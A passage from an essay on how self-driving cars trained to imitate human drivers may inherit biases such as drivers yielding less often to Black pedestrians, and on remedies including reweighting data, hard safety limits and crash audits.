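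If a second car never stops, and one in ten of the drivers who would have stopped takes over and brakes, the car would get 59 corrections in favour of White pedestrians and 49 in favour of Black pedestrians. Both cars initially treated everyone alike, but the drivers' corrections to both favour White pedestrians.

Learning what people outside the car think requires asking them. Kahn and colleagues held three focus groups with Black residents of Portland, who said that drivers failed to stop for them or intruded on their space in crosswalks, which made walking more stressful. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it uses feedback from communities as well as riders to find driving that needs improvement. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise agreed to speak to Austin's Bicycle Advisory Council after one of its cars entered a bike lane. Cruise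 said that the car would not have done this if a cyclist had been in the lane. Such contacts are especially important for driverless services, because there is no driver to take over on a cyclist's behalf.

### Where engineers add values of their own

Engineers also influence what a car learns by choosing which recordings to use. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's fleet can produce about 500 years of driving data every day. Most of it is uneventful, so the company collects only what it has identified as interesting, such as an encounter with a school bus or a fire engine. This is a sensible way to find rare hazards, but it could leave out most of the uneventful passes that show how much room people normally give cyclists.

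Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023) says that Tesla also graded video clips and used only those that resembled the driving of a "five-star Uber driver". Passengers award those stars, so this standard leaves out the people outside the car. A driver who passes cyclists smoothly but too closely might get five stars, while one who waits behind them might get four. The phrase may only have been shorthand for good driving, but anyone who grades clips still needs some standard for what counts as good.

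Labelling involves similar choices. When Ren and colleagues trained their scorer to favour paths close to the recorded one, they gave moments in the six seconds before a takeover a tenth of the usual weight. The lower weight makes sense if the car was driving badly in those seconds, but it reduces the influence of a good example if the driver took over only because the car was waiting patiently behind a cyclist.

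Engineers must also decide what to measure. Ren and colleagues checked their scorer on 154 recordings of expert driving without takeovers. They measured how far the path it chose was from the expert's:

average error = sum of the distances between the two paths at each moment / number of moments

Over six seconds, the average error was 1.56 metres, compared with 1.75 metres for a version that had learned only to match recorded paths. The measure ignores direction, so a path half a metre closer to a cyclist than the expert's has the same error as one half a metre further away.

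Tesla's supporters often count the miles between critical interventions. In January 2025, Musk praised data from drivers showing an average of 724 miles on highways, up from 85 with earlier versions (Fortune, 2025). Fewer interventions probably mean fewer serious mistakes. But the figure depends on what drivers notice and object to, so it could also rise if a car became more comfortable for its occupants without becoming safer for anyone else.

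### From what drivers do to what cars should do

The case for copying people is strongest where good driving depends on skills that are hard to put into words. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a Tesla waits while some chickens cross the road, including a straggler. In another, it backs up and goes around a group of geese standing still. To judge whether the birds intend to cross, the car has to use small cues, such as how their legs are moving, and engineers could hardly write a rule for every one. Love of All Wisdom's *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026) adds that people also learn to act well by generalising from examples.

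People copy other drivers too, but they also learn in other ways. A teenager who picks up a parent's driving habits also studies the law, hears other people complain and may eventually decide that the parent drives badly. A model that only imitates has no comparable way to reject an example.

Another argument for copying human drivers is that road users rely on one another to behave as usual. If a car stops at a crosswalk on a two-lane road where nobody normally stops, the driver behind may run into it, and a pedestrian who starts to cross may be hit by a car in the next lane. So how people drive is evidence of what others expect, and therefore of what is safe. This could be a good reason for Waymo's cars to consider whether other cars are yielding.

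Expectations can change quickly, though. At the second Portland junction, the share of crossings in which the first driver stopped rose from 2.8% to 55% within nine months, after the city added paint and signs. Drivers are unlikely to have come to value pedestrians' safety twenty times as much. A model trained on the earlier recordings would have learned to drive past people at a junction where nearly everyone could soon get across. A large fleet also helps create expectations. If drivers copy the car in front, as Goddard and colleagues suspect, a fleet that yields reliably might lead other drivers to yield more often.

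The main objection to copying drivers is that people often do things they would not endorse. Goddard and colleagues think their results fit unconscious attitudes better than deliberate discrimination, although their experiment could not establish which was the cause. Coughenour said much the same about the Las Vegas experiment in an article from her university, UNLV. Many of these drivers might be dismayed to learn how they had behaved. When given the option, most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to disregard personal features, but a car that copied the Portland drivers might take those features into account.

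People's actions sometimes show what they care about more accurately than their survey answers do, and a defender of imitation could cite this as a reason to train cars on recorded driving. Someone who says they care about cyclists but always passes them closely probably cares less than they say. But that doesn't justify building a car that passes just as closely, because cyclists are entitled to enough room even if many drivers don't give it to them.

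Some unequal treatment is acceptable. Goddard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians who carried a cane. Most people would want a car to keep that habit and drop the racial bias. Both appear in the recordings only as differences in how often drivers stop, so the reason to treat them differently has to come from outside the recordings. Such reasons include the greater difficulty disabled people have in crossing and the principle that race should make no difference.

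To avoid the problem by copying only good drivers, engineers would first have to decide which drivers are good. Tesla made such a decision when it graded its clips, and regulators made one for Tesla when they insisted on full stops. Surveys would not be enough to settle such questions, because a majority can favor imposing unfair risks on a minority.

A habit can also do more harm in a fleet than among individual drivers. In Portland, when the first driver did not stop for a Black pedestrian, another driver usually did within seconds. If every car on the street used the same policy and none stopped for him, he would have to wait for a gap in the traffic.

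Recorded driving is good evidence of how to carry out a manoeuvre and of what other road users expect, but much weaker evidence of how to divide risk, especially when the person who bears the risk has no influence on the driver. Even where drivers' values are a good guide, a driving log is often consistent with more than one set of values.

### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

A company can ask drivers for their reasons. Schwager and colleagues did this on ordinary commutes, and Fortune (2025) describes a tracker that lets volunteers testing Tesla's software record problems on the car's screen as they happen. So drivers are willing to give this information, at least in small or enthusiastic groups. In Zhu and colleagues' motorway simulation, even a simple rating of how late each takeover came reduced failures. But none of these projects tested whether drivers' explanations made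 a car treat other people better, and they all relied on what the driver had noticed.

Reviewers watching the recordings could find some of what drivers miss. In the 2014 Portland experiment, observers agreed almost perfectly on whether the first car stopped, how many cars passed and how long the pedestrian waited. Reviewers with a clear video could probably count failures to yield just as reliably, even when the driver had not taken over. Tesla has used people to grade clips, but the published accounts do not compare cars trained with and without this grading.

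Engineers can also give some recordings more weight. If each stop for a Black pedestrian in the second Portland experiment counted one and a half times, the rate in the training data would rise from 49% to match the rate for White pedestrians:

(1.5 × 49) / (1.5 × 49 + 51) = 59%

But someone would have to label the pedestrians by race, and 41% of the examples would still teach the car to drive on. Discarding every recording in which a driver failed to yield would be simpler, but at this crosswalk it would remove nearly half of the data. Tesla's extra training at stop signs is the closest example from real cars, and it did not fully work in the 2023 demonstration. Ren and colleagues tested their weights in simulation, but measured only how the weights affected the automated checks.

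Hard limits work even if the training data are unfair. Waymo describes a separate safety system that checks every path its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks them or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says systems that go straight from sensor data to steering commands cannot meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios notes the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo over newer rivals. Neither account compares the cars' driving with and without the safety system.

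Engineers could also limit the risk to each person. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does this, but they tested it only in simulation. Such a limit cannot protect anyone the car fails to detect, and it has to be specific enough for software to check. Software can check whether a car stopped for someone in a crosswalk, but it needs a minimum distance for each speed to check whether the car left a cyclist enough room.

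Crash audits have already begun to separate results by type of road user. GHSA's *Waymos Get In Way Fewer Serious Crashes With Cyclists And Pedestrians* (2025), from an association of American state road safety offices, reports that Waymo's cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers. Separate crash results are more useful to cyclists and pedestrians than a single success rate, but they do not show whether a car makes some of them wait longer than others or stops closer to them.

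Researchers could find out by repeating the Portland experiments with automated cars. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 59% and 49%, they would need about 390 crossings by each group, preferably with many more than three people in each. A simulator would make this cheaper. Tesla's can rebuild a recorded scene and change what happens in it. Elluswamy presents this as a way to re-run old failures and add new hazards, but engineers could also change only the pedestrian's skin colour and see whether the car still stops in the same place. The model might not respond to a generated person as it would to a real one, so some of the crossings would still have to happen on a street.
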